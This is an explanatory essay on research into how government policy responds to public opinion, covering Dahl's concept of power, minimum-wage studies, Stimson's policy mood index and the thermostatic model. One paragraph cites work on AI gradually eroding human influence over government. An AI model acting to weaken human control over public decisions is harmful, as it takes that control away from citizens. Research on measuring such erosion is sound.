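# What studies of public opinion and policy show about people's influence over government

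## What it means for policy to respond to public opinion

Researchers who study policy responsiveness ask whether governments do what their citizens want, and whether they do it because citizens want it. They compare public opinion, mostly measured by surveys, with legislators' votes, laws and government spending. In *Measuring Political Inequality*, the political scientist Larry Bartels (2023) describes two approaches. Some researchers compare each elected official's choices with opinion among that official's constituents. Others compare a whole government's policies with the opinion of the whole public, across many issues or many years. Researchers have found positive associations with both approaches, but they disagree about what the associations mean. Bartels thinks part of the disagreement is verbal, because scholars use "representation", "responsiveness", "congruence" and "influence"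 to mean different things, or use different words for the same thing.

### Influence

Influence is how much an outcome would change if people's preferences changed, other things being equal. For example, the public has influence over the minimum wage if wanting a higher one would lead to a higher one. This definition compares what happens with what would have happened if people had wanted something different, which can't be observed.

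*The Concept of Power*, a 1957 paper by the political scientist Robert Dahl, measures power by how much one actor's attempt to influence another changes the probability that the other acts. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. But a policeman has power if he makes cars turn at a junction where most would otherwise go straight. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the President appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance when the President stays silent, the President's power over that decision is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the President's power is zero, even if the Senate often does what the President wants.

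Dahl's formula applies only when someone acts. On most policies, most citizens only hold an opinion, so later writers replaced acts with preferences. Bartels credits this change to Jack Nagel's 1975 book, *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, which treats power as a positive causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, and proposes statistical models to estimate it.

People can also get what they want through luck. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss the political philosopher Brian Barry's version of this idea. Barry defines luck as a person's chance of getting the result they want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying adds to that chance. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Lukes and Haglund doubt this distinction. They argue that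 a group that gets what it wants year after year cannot owe that to chance, and that owners of capital constrain politicians just through their ordinary business activity. Defining influence by preferences instead of effort answers part of this objection, because if a government drops a tax that investors would dislike, policy depends on what investors want even if none of them lobbies. It leaves unanswered their other objection, that powerful people help shape what everyone else wants.

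People who worry that AI will gradually erode human influence over government want to measure whether policy responds to public opinion, because a nation could keep getting policies it likes after its wishes had stopped mattering. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the research organisation RAND find no widely accepted metric for this erosion. Figures on AI adoption are a poor substitute because, according to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, they do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them.

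### Shifts that nobody arranged

The direct way to measure the public's influence would be to change public opinion, hold everything else constant and see how the government responds. Researchers can't do this, so they rely on differences in opinion that arise on their own. For example, support for a higher minimum wage may rise over several years or be higher in one state than in another, or one proposal may be popular while another is not.

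Studies of real shifts in public opinion are realistic because they involve actual citizens, officials who face elections, and outcomes such as laws or budgets. But researchers can't control what causes the shifts, or their size and direction. An event that changes opinion may also change policy independently of opinion. Bartels gives the example of defence. When a foreign threat grows, the public may want more military spending, and ministers may spend more because of their own strategic judgment. Opinion and spending would then rise together even if no minister looked at a poll.

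### The basic equation

Most studies fit some version of a straight line:

Policy = a + B × Preferences + e

Each observation pairs a policy with what the relevant public wanted, such as a state's minimum wage with opinion in that state, or a legislator's vote with opinion in the district. The slope, B, is the amount by which policy rises when preferences rise by one unit, and is usually called responsiveness. The intercept, a, is the level of policy on the line when preferences are zero. If policy and preferences are measured on the same scale and the slope is one, the intercept is the constant amount by which policy is above or below what people want. The error, e, covers everything else that moves a particular policy off the line, such as the party in power, a budget crisis or a court ruling.

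Suppose that citizens of three states want minimum wages of $10, $12 and $14, and get $7.50, $9.50 and $11.50. If we plot the actual minimum wage against the one citizens want, the slope is one, since each extra dollar wanted goes with an extra dollar in the actual minimum. The intercept is minus $2.50, so every state's minimum is $2.50 lower than its citizens want. If all three states instead had a minimum wage of $12, the slope would be zero, but citizens of the middle state would have the minimum they want.

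The minimum wage suits this comparison because researchers can measure both opinion and policy in dollars. *Responsiveness without Representation* (Simonovits, Guess and Nagler 2019) did so for the American states and found that minimum wages were lower than people wanted. According to a report in the Concord Monitor, the shortfall was $2.56 an hour in most states and $0.90 less where citizens can put legislation on the ballot themselves. *Stability and change in the opinion–policy relationship* (Simonovits and Bor 2023) repeated the comparison for 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2021, a period in which Americans came to want markedly higher minimum wages. Averaged across states, policy rose closely in step with opinion and the shortfall stayed about the same size, which is roughly the first of the two imaginary cases, a slope near one with a persistent nonzero intercept. But in many states policy lagged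 and the gap widened, while in others policy moved further than opinion had and closed the gap.

### Congruence

Congruence is a match between policy and what the public or its majority wants, whatever caused the match. Congruence and responsiveness can each occur without the other. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, gives an example in which responding leaves citizens worse off than not responding. The minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but then they change their minds and want $11. A government that responds dollar for dollar raises the wage to $12, which is still a dollar too high, whereas ignoring the change would give citizens what they now want.

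Matsusaka also checked whether responsiveness and congruence go together in practice. He used 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that opponents later forced to a referendum, so each district's returns show what its voters thought of the same law their legislator had voted on. Legislators sided with their district's majority 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. Each additional percentage point of support in the district went with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote. Across individual laws and chambers, this slope did not predict how often legislators matched their district's majority. When he compared groups of legislators, such as men and women, the more responsive group was sometimes more congruent and sometimes less. Laws that end in a referendum are more contentious than most, so the 66% may not hold for ordinary legislation. The finding that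 one measure cannot substitute for the other is safer, because it also follows from the minimum-wage case.

Matsusaka asks what purpose the slope from a regression of policy on preferences serves if it does not measure congruence, or how well policy matches opinion. On Bartels's account, researchers who run these regressions are trying to estimate influence, whether or not they succeed. To judge congruence, a researcher has to put opinion and policy on the same scale, which surveys rarely allow because they seldom ask how much of a policy people would like. A respondent who supports raising the minimum wage to $12 may really prefer $15, or $11. Estimating influence doesn't require a common scale, but it does require a defensible claim about cause, which is harder to establish.

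Policy can respond strongly to public opinion and still often differ from what the majority wants. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated opinion in each American state on 39 policies, including ones on abortion and education. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion, even after they controlled for other influences, but matched the majority's view only half the time.

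### Ten issues

Policy can often match public opinion without being influenced by it. Ryan (2026), in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*, introduces an exchange in the *Journal of Public Policy* that includes a worked example of a society facing ten issues. The richest tenth ("the affluent") and everyone else ("average citizens") agree on most of them. The example's cases differ in how many issues the two groups disagree on and which group wins.

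| Issues in dispute | Disputes that average citizens win | Issues on which they get what they want | Their influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 of 10 (80%) | None |
| 4 | 2 | 8 of 10 (80%) | Some |
| 4 | 1 | 7 of 10 (70%) | Some |

In the top row, average citizens get most of what they want only because they happen to agree with the people who decide. Political scientists call this coincidental representation. If average citizens had wanted the opposite on all ten issues, they would have got the same ten policies. If this society moved from the top row to the bottom one, the match would fall from 80% to 70%, and an observer might report that democracy was declining even though average citizens had gained some influence.

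The example assumes that a win on a disputed issue reflects influence, but in real cases that inference is shaky. A proposal that the affluent support and average citizens oppose may fail because a court strikes it down or a committee never reaches it. Average citizens influenced the result only if it would have been different had they wanted something else.

A slope can mislead in the same way. In the top row, average citizens might favour five of the ten proposals and oppose the other five, disagreeing with the affluent on one proposal in each group. Four of the five proposals they favour would then pass, as would one of the five they oppose. A proposal's chance of passing would be 80% with their support and 20% without it, which looks like strong responsiveness. But every proposal the affluent favour passes and every one they oppose fails, whatever average citizens think. Once the analyst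 holds the views of the affluent fixed, the slope for average citizens drops to zero. Responsiveness is evidence of influence only to the extent that the analyst has accounted for everything else that varies with opinion.

A single figure also can't show whether a government is doing well. Scudder and Grillos, writing in the same forum, ask "compared to what?" Zero is the wrong reference point, because citizens and their representatives will agree on some things even when neither is responding to the other. A perfect match is also wrong, because a majority may want to strip a minority of its rights. Scudder and Grillos recommend comparing the figures across countries, issues, groups and periods.

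### Where the differences in opinion come from

A researcher can estimate a slope only if preferences vary. They vary between places, between issues and over time, and an experimenter can deliberately create a limited kind of variation.

Researchers can compare places to see whether publics that want more of a policy have more of it, as Lax and Phillips did with states and Matsusaka did with legislative districts. This comparison cannot show whether a state's policy would change if opinion there changed, because people may have grown used to the policies they live under. Bartels raises this doubt about the welfare state. Rich democracies with more public support for a large government role also have higher social spending, but long-standing differences in the size of their welfare states may have shaped what citizens think government should do.

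Researchers can also compare issues within one country to see whether popular proposals become law more often than unpopular ones. If the surveys record respondents' incomes, researchers can examine whose support improves a proposal's chances. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used this approach to argue that American policy follows the preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups. Its weakness is that it covers only the issues pollsters choose to ask about, which tend to be controversial.

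Following one public over time comes closest to the definition of influence, since the researcher can see whether policy changes after the same people change their minds. Dahl illustrated why the order of events matters by imagining a company president whose senior staff instantly comply with every new policy, until an investigator learns that the head of sales had suggested each one beforehand. Timing can rule out some explanations of who influences whom, but it cannot exclude an outside event that moves opinion first and policy a little later. The data series are also short. Bartels examines one attempt to tell whether government spending follows some party, education or income groups more than others, and judges its fifteen to thirty-three annual readings too few.

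Experiments give researchers more control but answer a narrower question, because researchers can change what legislators know about voters' opinions but not the opinions themselves. Before a special session of the New Mexico legislature in 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the members. Those members were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents. This shows that legislators will use good information when they receive it, but not that they seek it out. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded from a later field experiment that most state legislators do not care about learning what the public thinks. Researchers can set public opinion at will only in hypothetical cases. When researchers presented such cases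 to more than 2,000 Danish and Dutch politicians, the stated public opinion strongly affected how the politicians said they would vote, but they were not deciding on real laws.

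## The case that policy follows the public's mood

Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson argued in *Dynamic Representation* (1995) that American policy follows changes in what the public as a whole wants from government. When Americans want government to do more, policy moves left some years later, and when they want it to do less, policy moves right. They measured what the public wants with Stimson's index of policy mood, which combines many survey questions into a single series. They later developed the argument in the book *The Macro Polity*, which covers American politics from the 1950s to 1996.

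Most voters pay little attention to the details of government, but Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson (2001) argue in the chapter *Public Opinion and Policy Making* that the public can set the direction of policy without designing it. They admit that, at first glance, programmes such as Lyndon Johnson's Great Society must have come from somewhere other than public demand. Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1994) write in *Opinion and Policy* that many citizens have meaningful preferences about whether government should do more or less about a problem, but none about the details that officials settle. For example, a voter may want government to do more about health care without having a view on what hospitals should charge for a scan. A legislator choosing between two versions of a health bill can still follow that preference by picking the more generous one.

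*Public Opinion at the Macro Level* (Erikson 2012), a summary of the book, adds that the public as a whole behaves more sensibly than its typical member, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group. Small shifts also matter a lot when the parties are evenly matched. In 2010, for example, Republicans won back the House of Representatives after the national vote shifted by eight percentage points, or about one voter in twelve.

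Erikson also believes that when opinion moves, mostly well-informed people have changed their minds. But Enns and Kellstedt, in *Policy Mood and Political Sophistication*, found that people at all levels of political sophistication generally changed opinion at the same time between 1972 and 2004. They sorted respondents to a long-running national survey by sophistication and built a mood index for each group from 31 questions. They argue that even the least sophisticated people hear news about the economy and adjust their political views in response. If they are right, mood is a better measure of the whole public than Erikson's account implies.

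### How policy mood is built

Pollsters rarely ask the same question every year. They drop questions when an issue fades and add new ones when another appears, so surveys from the early 1950s contain questions about domestic communism but none about climate change. Stimson (2017) used 154 questions to build the index for 1952 to 2016 in *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion*. A table of those questions across 65 years has 10,010 cells, and about two thirds of them are empty. Standard methods for finding what many variables have in common, such as principal components analysis, can't handle so many gaps.

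Stimson's method starts by giving each question one score for each year in which pollsters asked it:

Score = 100 × left answers / (left answers + right answers)

"Left" here means liberal in the American sense, so wanting more government spending on health care counts as left. If 45% of respondents want more spending, 30% want less, and the rest have no view or like things as they are, the score is 100 × 45/(45 + 30), or 60.

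Scores for different questions are not comparable, because wording affects how many people agree. A score of 66 on the environment and 55 on health care does not mean people are further left on the environment. Stimson's index assumes only that a question is comparable with exactly the same question at other times. He takes the ratio of a question's scores in two years (a "dyad") as evidence of how general opinion changed between them. He gave the same explanation to a blogger who had wondered what a "liberal" view of inflation could be, according to Mother Jones' *James Stimson Answers My Questions About the Stimson Mood Index* (2019).

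In the following imaginary example, pollsters ask two questions over three years, and each question misses a year.

| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on health care | 50 | 55 | Not asked |
| Score on the environment | Not asked | 66 | 60 |
| Average of the available scores | 50 | 60.5 | 60 |
| Index built from ratios | 100 | 110 | 100 |

Simply averaging the available scores would misleadingly show opinion moving sharply left and staying there, because the environment question gets more left answers than the health question and pollsters only began asking it in 2002. Using ratios instead, we set the index for the last year, 2003, at an arbitrary 100 and work backwards. The environment score was 66 in 2002 and 60 in 2003, a ratio of 1.1, so the index for 2002 is 110. Only the health question was asked in both 2001 and 2002. Its score in 2001 was 50/55 of its score in 2002,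 so the index for 2001 is 110 × 50/55, or 100. The index shows that opinion moved left and then returned to where it started, even though no single question covers the whole period.

With more questions, the estimates for a year usually differ. Suppose pollsters had also asked the environment question in 2001 and the score was 63. The health question still gives 100, but the environment question gives 105 (100 × 63/60), and the simple average is 102.5. Stimson instead weights each question by its validity, the proportion of its variation over time that it shares with the index. If the validities were 0.8 for health and 0.2 for the environment, the estimate would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 105, or 101.

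The index weights each question by its validity, which is how closely the question follows the index, so neither can be computed without the other. Stimson's program therefore computes them repeatedly. It starts by giving every question a validity of one and computing an index. It then measures how closely each question follows that index, uses the results as new weights, and computes the index again. It stops when no validity changes by more than 0.001. Questions that have little to do with the common movement end up with little weight, so the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand which questions belong.

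Working backwards gives later surveys more weight than earlier ones. The program therefore also works forwards from the first year, then averages the two series and converts the result back into the units of the surveys. A mood of 60 means the typical question, weighted by validity, gets 60% left-wing answers.

The program also smooths the series during estimation, on the assumption that real opinion changes more gradually than survey results do. Each smoothed value is a weighted average of the current reading and the one before:

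Smoothed value = α × current reading + (1 − α) × previous reading

The program estimates α from the data. If α is 0.8 and the readings are 60 and then 65, the second becomes 64. Smoothing makes the most difference in years with few surveys. Stimson prefers to smooth but says readers need not share that preference. Because the program smooths in both directions, each year's figure contains some information from later surveys, which makes it harder to tell whether opinion or policy moved first. This effect is small where surveys are plentiful.

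### How accurate the index is

Stimson tested the method on artificial data, so that he knew the right answer. He generated a smooth wave, made five imaginary questions follow it and added random sampling error. The index correlated at 0.983 with the true wave when the errors were largest, and at 0.999 when they were smallest. So the method is good at removing sampling error. But the artificial questions had no movements of their own, and real questions can. Support for environmental spending, for example, may rise after an oil spill that doesn't change opinion on anything else.

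He also tried the method on six questions about spending priorities that the General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans, had asked in every round since 1973. Because these data had no gaps, he could run principal components analysis too, and the two resulting series correlated at 0.986.

A third comparison used an index that the political scientists Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw built with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Their method treats a question that gets fewer left-leaning answers as a harder item on the same test, while Stimson's allows that the question may measure something else. They also left out every question that asked whether government should do more or less than it does now, which Stimson considers an important part of his index. The two indexes still had a correlation of 0.78, which suggests that the swings in mood do not come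 from one statistical technique or one type of question.

*Estimating the Political Center* (McGann 2014) identifies the assumption about ratios as the key one and proposes an item-response alternative. The assumption is questionable when scores are very high or very low. A rise from 10 to 20 doubles a score, but a rise from 80 to 90 increases it by only an eighth, and there is no obvious reason to think opinion moved eight times as far in the first case. Most questions in these surveys divide the public more evenly than that, so the distortion is probably modest.

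### Two channels

Stimson and his co-authors think mood affects policy through two channels. One is replacement. Voters elect more Democrats when mood is liberal and more Republicans when it is conservative. The parties want different policies, so policy changes once the winners enact their programmes.

The other channel is what Stimson and colleagues call rational anticipation. Officials who want to keep their jobs notice shifts in public opinion and respond before the next election, so policy can change even if every incumbent wins. According to Erikson, this happens only if politicians care about re-election and enough voters notice what Congress does. If either condition failed, the public could change policy only by electing a different party.

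Two equations show how researchers separate the channels:

Party = c + d × Mood + u

Policy = a + b × Mood + f × Party + e

"Party" is the strength of the Democrats in government, and "policy" is how liberal the government's output is. The replacement effect is d × f, where d is the Democratic strength added by a one-point rise in mood and f is the effect of each unit of that strength on policy. The anticipation effect is b, the effect of mood on policy when party strength stays the same. Suppose a one-point rise in mood adds ten Democratic seats, and those seats lead to one additional liberal law. If the same rise in mood would lead to another liberal law even with no change in seats, the total effect is two laws, one from replacement and one from anticipation.

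In practice, b includes every link between mood and policy except the balance between the parties. If voters replace a cautious Democrat with a bolder one, party strength stays the same and the change appears in the equations as anticipation. Elections also inform the officials who survive them. The elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994 became known as mandates, and members of Congress took the results and the press's interpretation of them as signs that their own constituents' views had shifted. Their response was anticipation, but it would not have happened without the elections.

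Replacement also works less reliably than it might seem, because voters judge parties on more than policy. Erikson finds that the balance of Democrats and Republicans in the public depends mainly on how well things have gone under each party, especially in the economy. This balance has virtually no correlation with mood over time, and a slightly negative one close to elections. A liberal public may therefore elect a Republican because times are bad under a Democrat. Anticipation then matters more, since it could move the new president some way towards what the public wants.

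### House, Senate, presidency and Supreme Court

The 1995 article measured how liberal the activity of four institutions was, using indicators such as roll-call votes in Congress, interest groups' ratings of those votes, and the votes of Supreme Court justices. It also used the political direction of the briefs that the Solicitor General, the federal government's lawyer before the Supreme Court, filed in other parties' cases. Policy responded to changes in public opinion in each institution and in an analysis of the government as a whole.

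The strength of the response and the mix of channels varied between institutions, as Stimson and his co-authors say one would expect from the Constitution. Every member of the House faces the voters every two years. Senators serve for six years, with about a third of seats up at each election, so most can wait out a temporary swing in opinion. Presidents serve for four years and can win only two elections, so in a second term they have no re-election to anticipate.

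Supreme Court justices never face voters, so elections can change the Court only slowly, through the presidents who nominate justices and the senators who confirm them. If sitting justices respond directly to public opinion, it may be because they worry that elected officials will resist or ignore unpopular rulings. A correlation between rulings and opinion could also partly reflect the Court's effect on the public. Later research found that the public's mood at first moves against the direction of the Court's decisions, but moves towards it over the long run.

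Most of these indicators measure what officials support. The House may respond to a liberal public by voting for liberal bills, but policy doesn't change if the Senate blocks them. *The Macro Polity* therefore also looked at laws.

### Three laws for each point

The measure of laws is based on the political scientist David Mayhew's list of important laws passed by each two-year Congress. Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson counted the liberal laws on the list and subtracted the conservative ones. A Congress that passed seven liberal laws and two conservative ones would score five, about the average. The original series covered the Congresses from 1953–1954 to 1995–1996, and they later extended it to the end of George W. Bush's presidency.

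The score counts new laws rather than all existing liberal policy, because mood measures demand for change. A public with a liberal mood wants policy to move left from its current position, so researchers should look for new liberal laws in the following years.

Such laws do follow, after a delay. Erikson compares mood in one presidential term with laws in the next, such as mood in 1961–1964 with the laws of 1965–1968, and finds a strong correlation. He estimates that each percentage point of mood eventually leads to about three major laws. A two-point rise would then bring about six more liberal laws, six fewer conservative ones, or some combination, possibly over several Congresses. Both channels contributed. Mood affected which party won, and it still predicted laws when the analysis held the parties' strength constant.

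This effect is large compared with the average score of five. But the measure gives all important laws equal weight, so creating a national health programme counts the same as amending an existing one. If Congress never acts on a demand, the measure shows only an absence of laws.

George W. Bush's presidency is an exception, because laws became much more conservative than the change in mood would have predicted. Erikson thinks that unmet demand for liberal policy helped elect Barack Obama in 2008. On this reading, voters replaced officials who had failed to anticipate what they wanted. But a theory that lets policy follow mood after any delay, either because officials anticipate voters or because voters replace them, can explain almost any single episode after the fact. The evidence for it has to come from the pattern across many elections and Congresses.

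### Few observations

The evidence covers few elections or Congresses. The original series of laws covers 22 Congresses, and Erikson's comparison of presidential terms covers 1956 to 2004, at most 13 terms. Counting by year would give more observations but not much more information, because mood changes slowly from year to year.

Erikson's own results for presidential elections show the danger of relying on so few cases. He predicted the vote from mood, the division between Democrats and Republicans, and the average position of the two parties' platforms. These three variables explained 95% of the variation in the 12 elections from 1952 to 1996. When he added the three elections through 2008, the figure fell to 70%, though the model still predicted well and all three variables remained statistically significant. The estimate of three laws per point comes from the same few decades and could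 be similarly fragile.

Two time series can also show a false correlation when both have a trend. The number of televisions and the size of the federal budget both rose after 1950, so a regression of one on the other would show a strong relationship. Mood is less open to this problem because it is a stationary series, which means it tends to return to its average after a disturbance. For instance, it became more liberal during Ronald Reagan's eight years in office and more conservative during Bill Clinton's. Counting new laws instead of the total stock also helps. The stock of liberal laws would rise in almost any period, since the average Congress adds about five, but the number added can go up or down.

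Reverse causation would not easily explain the result either. If people came to like whatever Congress passed, liberal laws would make mood more liberal. Erikson instead finds that mood becomes more conservative after liberal laws, an example of thermostatic feedback. An outside event could still move mood first and laws later, and a single national series offers few ways to rule that out.

### One index for many issues

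Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's 1983 study compared opinion and policy one issue at a time. Mood combines opinions on many issues into one index, which makes sense only if those opinions move together, and to a large extent they do not. The common dimension typically explains somewhat under 40% of the variation in the questions that make up mood, so most of the movement in opinion on particular policies is sampling error or specific to the issue. By comparison, the common dimension explained 88% of the variation when Stimson applied his method to eleven pollsters' measurements of Donald Trump's approval in 2017.

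The index can still be useful, because the movement that questions share may be what politicians notice. Stimson (2012), in *On the Meaning & Measurement of Mood*, looked for more than one dimension and found two, economic and cultural, that were very highly correlated, so a single left-right index loses little for many purposes.

The standard index of policy mood, which tracks views on the size of government, misses much of what Americans want on crime. Their wish for harsher or milder punishment follows a separate, second dimension of mood. Political scientists who modelled federal criminal justice policy, using indicators from several stages of policymaking, found that it responded to this second dimension and not to the first. Anyone who compared the policy only with the standard index would have concluded that Washington ignored the public on crime. The result supports the claim that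 policy follows opinion, and suggests that officials can tell different public demands apart. But it also means that a weak link between policy and the standard index may come from measuring the wrong opinion.

Researchers now have the data to check this for other issues. *Policy Moods*, by Stimson and Coggins, divides nearly 400 poll questions, asked almost 8,000 times over 70 years, into separate series by policy area. *Beyond the Thermostat*, by Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), classifies 66 such series and finds that thermostatic feedback explains how opinion moves on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides, but not on nonpartisan issues or issues where opinion has changed in absolute terms. The evidence from the general index is therefore probably most informative about long-running disputes between Democrats and Republicans. It covers only domestic policy, so it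 can't show whether foreign policy follows the public.

### Evidence from the states

Studying the states helps get around the shortage of national data, because each state has its own public and its own government. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2018) measured how liberal each state's public and policies were from 1936 to 2014, separately for economic and social issues. They found that a liberal public predicted a later move to the left in policy on both kinds of issue, especially social ones.

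The state evidence is stronger than the national series, partly because many states over eight decades give far more observations than one country over four or five decades. The states also went through the same wars, recessions and presidencies, so researchers can test whether policy moved further left in states with more liberal publics. A national event that pushed every state in the same direction would not create that pattern, although an event that changed both opinion and policy in only some states could.

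The response in any one year is small, and large changes in policy come from small ones that accumulate over many years. A simple model shows how this can happen:

Policy next year = r × Policy this year + b × Opinion this year

Suppose, purely for illustration, that r is 0.95, so that policy mostly stays as it was, and b is 0.04. If a state's public becomes one unit more liberal and stays that way, policy moves by 0.04 units in the first year, about 0.32 after ten years and about 0.63 after thirty, gradually approaching b/(1 − r), or 0.8. A study of one legislative session would find almost no response to opinion, even though policy eventually moves most of the way. If opinion shifts back after two years, most of that response never happens.

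Caughey and Warshaw found that party control of state government accounted for only a fraction of the response. They concluded that much of it came from sitting officials adapting to opinion, contrary to the usual view that voters get their way mainly by changing the party in power. As in the national studies, some of the rest could also have come from voters replacing officials with others from the same party. In a state where one party always wins, a more liberal public might choose more liberal candidates in that party's primaries without changing party control.

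Responsiveness in the states increased over the period. It did not seem to depend on campaign finance rules or on direct democracy, which lets citizens vote on laws themselves. Simonovits and his colleagues found that minimum wages were closer to what people wanted in states where citizens could put legislation on the ballot. Both findings could be right, because Caughey and Warshaw estimated the slope between opinion and policy, and direct democracy could reduce a constant shortfall without changing that slope.

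### Whose mood

Policy mood averages the views of all survey respondents, and the models don't separately measure what rich people or organised interests want. Erikson acknowledges that when policy responds to opinion, we still have to ask whose opinion it is.

The omission could matter a great deal, as it did in the example of the ten issues. If the preferences of average citizens and the affluent always move together by the same amount, the slope for mood will be the same whether average citizens have all the influence or none. Enns and Kellstedt's finding that more and less sophisticated people change their minds together suggests that this is common, although they did not divide people by income.

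If lobbying by organised interests affects policy but is unrelated to the public's mood, leaving it out makes the predictions less accurate without biasing the slope for mood. But if business groups, for example, lobby harder against regulation when the public's mood turns conservative, the slope will include some of the effect of their lobbying. Critics who think policy follows wealthy people and interest groups go further and call the link between public opinion and policy largely spurious.

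## The case that public and policy correct each other

Erikson found that the public's mood becomes more conservative after Congress passes liberal laws. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien 1995) offered a general explanation for such reactions. A thermostat turns the heat on when a room is colder than its setting and off once the room is warm enough. Similarly, people who think the country spends too little on defence ask for more, but less insistently as the budget grows, and they want cuts if it grows too large.

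Public opinion and policy can correct each other only if officials act on what the public wants and the public notices what officials do. Wlezien stresses the second condition. If people kept asking for more spending regardless of the budget, politicians would gain nothing by providing it and would learn little from polls.

### What surveys measure

The thermostatic model starts from an identity:

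R = P* − P

P is the actual level of policy, such as the defence budget. P* is the level the public prefers. R, the relative preference, is how much more (or less) the public wants than it gets. If the public wants a budget of $320 billion and gets $300 billion, R is $20 billion. R falls to zero if the budget rises to $320 billion, but also if the public comes to want only $300 billion. Demand for more spending can therefore drop without anyone changing their mind about the right amount.

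Wlezien assumes only that some people want more spending than others do, and he takes the person in the middle to represent the public. He doesn't suppose that people have a figure in mind, which he says would "border on the absurd".

Surveys rarely measure P*, but they often measure R. Americans who take the General Social Survey, for example, say whether they think the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, health and other things. Researchers subtract the percentage who say "too much" from the percentage who say "too little" and call the result net support. This measure is crude because between a quarter and a half of respondents choose "about the right amount", and some of them are much closer than others to wanting more spending.

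### The two equations

Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, a working paper that they later developed into a book, use one equation for the public's reaction to policy and another for the government's reaction to the public. The equation for the public is:

R = a + b × P + c × W + e

R is net support and P is spending in the same year. Nobody has measured the preferred level, so W stands in for it. W consists of things that probably change how much people want, such as fear of a foreign enemy or the state of the economy, and c is their effect on net support. The intercept is a and the error is e. The thermostatic model predicts that b is negative, meaning that net support falls as spending rises. In the identity b would be exactly −1, but here R is in percentage points and P is in billions of dollars, so the model predicts only the sign.

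The equation for the government is:

Change in P = k + g × R + h × Z + u

R now comes from the previous year, because governments set most of each year's budget the year before. If g is positive, spending grows more after the public has asked for more. Z covers other causes, such as which party is in power, h is their effect, k is the intercept, and u is the error. Soroka and Wlezien caution that a positive g doesn't prove that politicians respond to the public, since both may be responding to something else.

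### A demand that disappears as the government meets it

Suppose the public wants 100 units of some policy and gets 100. Then the public's preferred level jumps to 120 and stays there, and each year the government closes half the remaining gap.

| Year | Preferred level | Policy | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| 3 | 120 | 115 | 5 |
| 4 | 120 | 117.5 | 2.5 |

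In the equations, b is −1 and g is 0.5. The public wants 120 throughout, but someone who saw only the survey results, in the last column, might conclude that it had lost interest. Someone who compared the last two columns would find that policy was highest when demand was lowest, and might conclude that the government was defying the public. We can see the government's response only when we compare demand with the next change in policy. Policy rises by 10 after demand of 20, and by 5 after demand of 10.

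The better a government responds to demand for more spending, the faster that demand fades from the surveys. If the government closed the whole gap between preferred and actual spending before the next survey, the survey series would be flat. A flat series can therefore mean that the government responded promptly or that the preferred level never moved. Spending data can help distinguish the two. If spending rose by 20 while demand for more stayed the same, the preferred level must have risen by 20 too. But this inference fails if the public doesn't notice what the government spends, because then changes in the budget wouldn't affect demand.

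### American defence and social spending

Wlezien tested the public's half of the model on American data from 1977 to 1991. He measured policy by inflation-adjusted appropriations, the money that Congress authorises agencies to commit. His proxy for the preferred level of defence spending was the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it.

When defence appropriations rose by 1%, net support for defence spending fell by 2.7 percentage points, with attitudes to the Soviet Union held constant. When net dislike of the Soviet Union rose by one point, net support rose by about 0.7 points that year and another 0.6 the next. The analysis uses only 15 annual observations, but the 2.7-point estimate is fairly robust. Leaving out 1981 and 1982, when appropriations grew fastest, reduced it only to 2.5 points. Defence appropriations and net support still moved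 in opposite directions when Wlezien left out attitudes to the Soviet Union.

Wlezien studied social spending on big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. Except in welfare, appropriations for an area had little effect on support for spending in that area. But when total appropriations for the five areas rose by 1%, net support in each area fell by about 0.18 points. His explanation is that people hear that a president has cut social programmes without hearing which ones. The 0.18 estimate uses 75 observations, from five areas over 15 years, but only 15 different values of total appropriations, so it rests on less information than 75 independent observations would provide.

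The public's reaction to defence spending was 15 times as large as its reaction to social spending. When a greater Soviet threat made Americans want more defence spending, their support for social spending fell, but wanting more social spending did not reduce their support for defence spending.

Americans reacted when Congress approved the money, rather than when agencies spent it, so they must have learned about it from the news or from other people. They also reacted quickly, and most of the reaction seen in March surveys was already present in polls from the previous December, just after Congress had made its decisions. An earlier study by Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett had found no such feedback. Wlezien attributes this partly to their averaging all of a year's polls, which mixed opinion from before the budget decision with opinion from after it. He warns that such averaging hides the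 public's reaction to policy and exaggerates the government's reaction to the public.

The public's preferred level of spending also seemed to rise on its own. Wlezien estimates that Americans wanted about 4% more defence spending and 8% more social spending each year, after inflation and with everything else in the model unchanged. Congress would have had to increase appropriations at those rates to keep net support steady.

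American preferences drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. If the government had fully met the public's demands, net support would have settled quickly, as in the example above, so Wlezien infers that policy only partly followed opinion.

### The United States, Britain and Canada

Soroka and Wlezien then asked whether the model works outside the United States, and whether political institutions affect how well. In a federal country, several governments may spend money on the same thing, which makes it harder for people to tell whether spending has gone up. They therefore expected the public to react most in Britain, which was highly centralised, less in the United States and least in Canada. But they expected the American government to respond most reliably, because Congress can correct a president who does too much or too little, whereas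 a British or Canadian cabinet usually controls the legislature.

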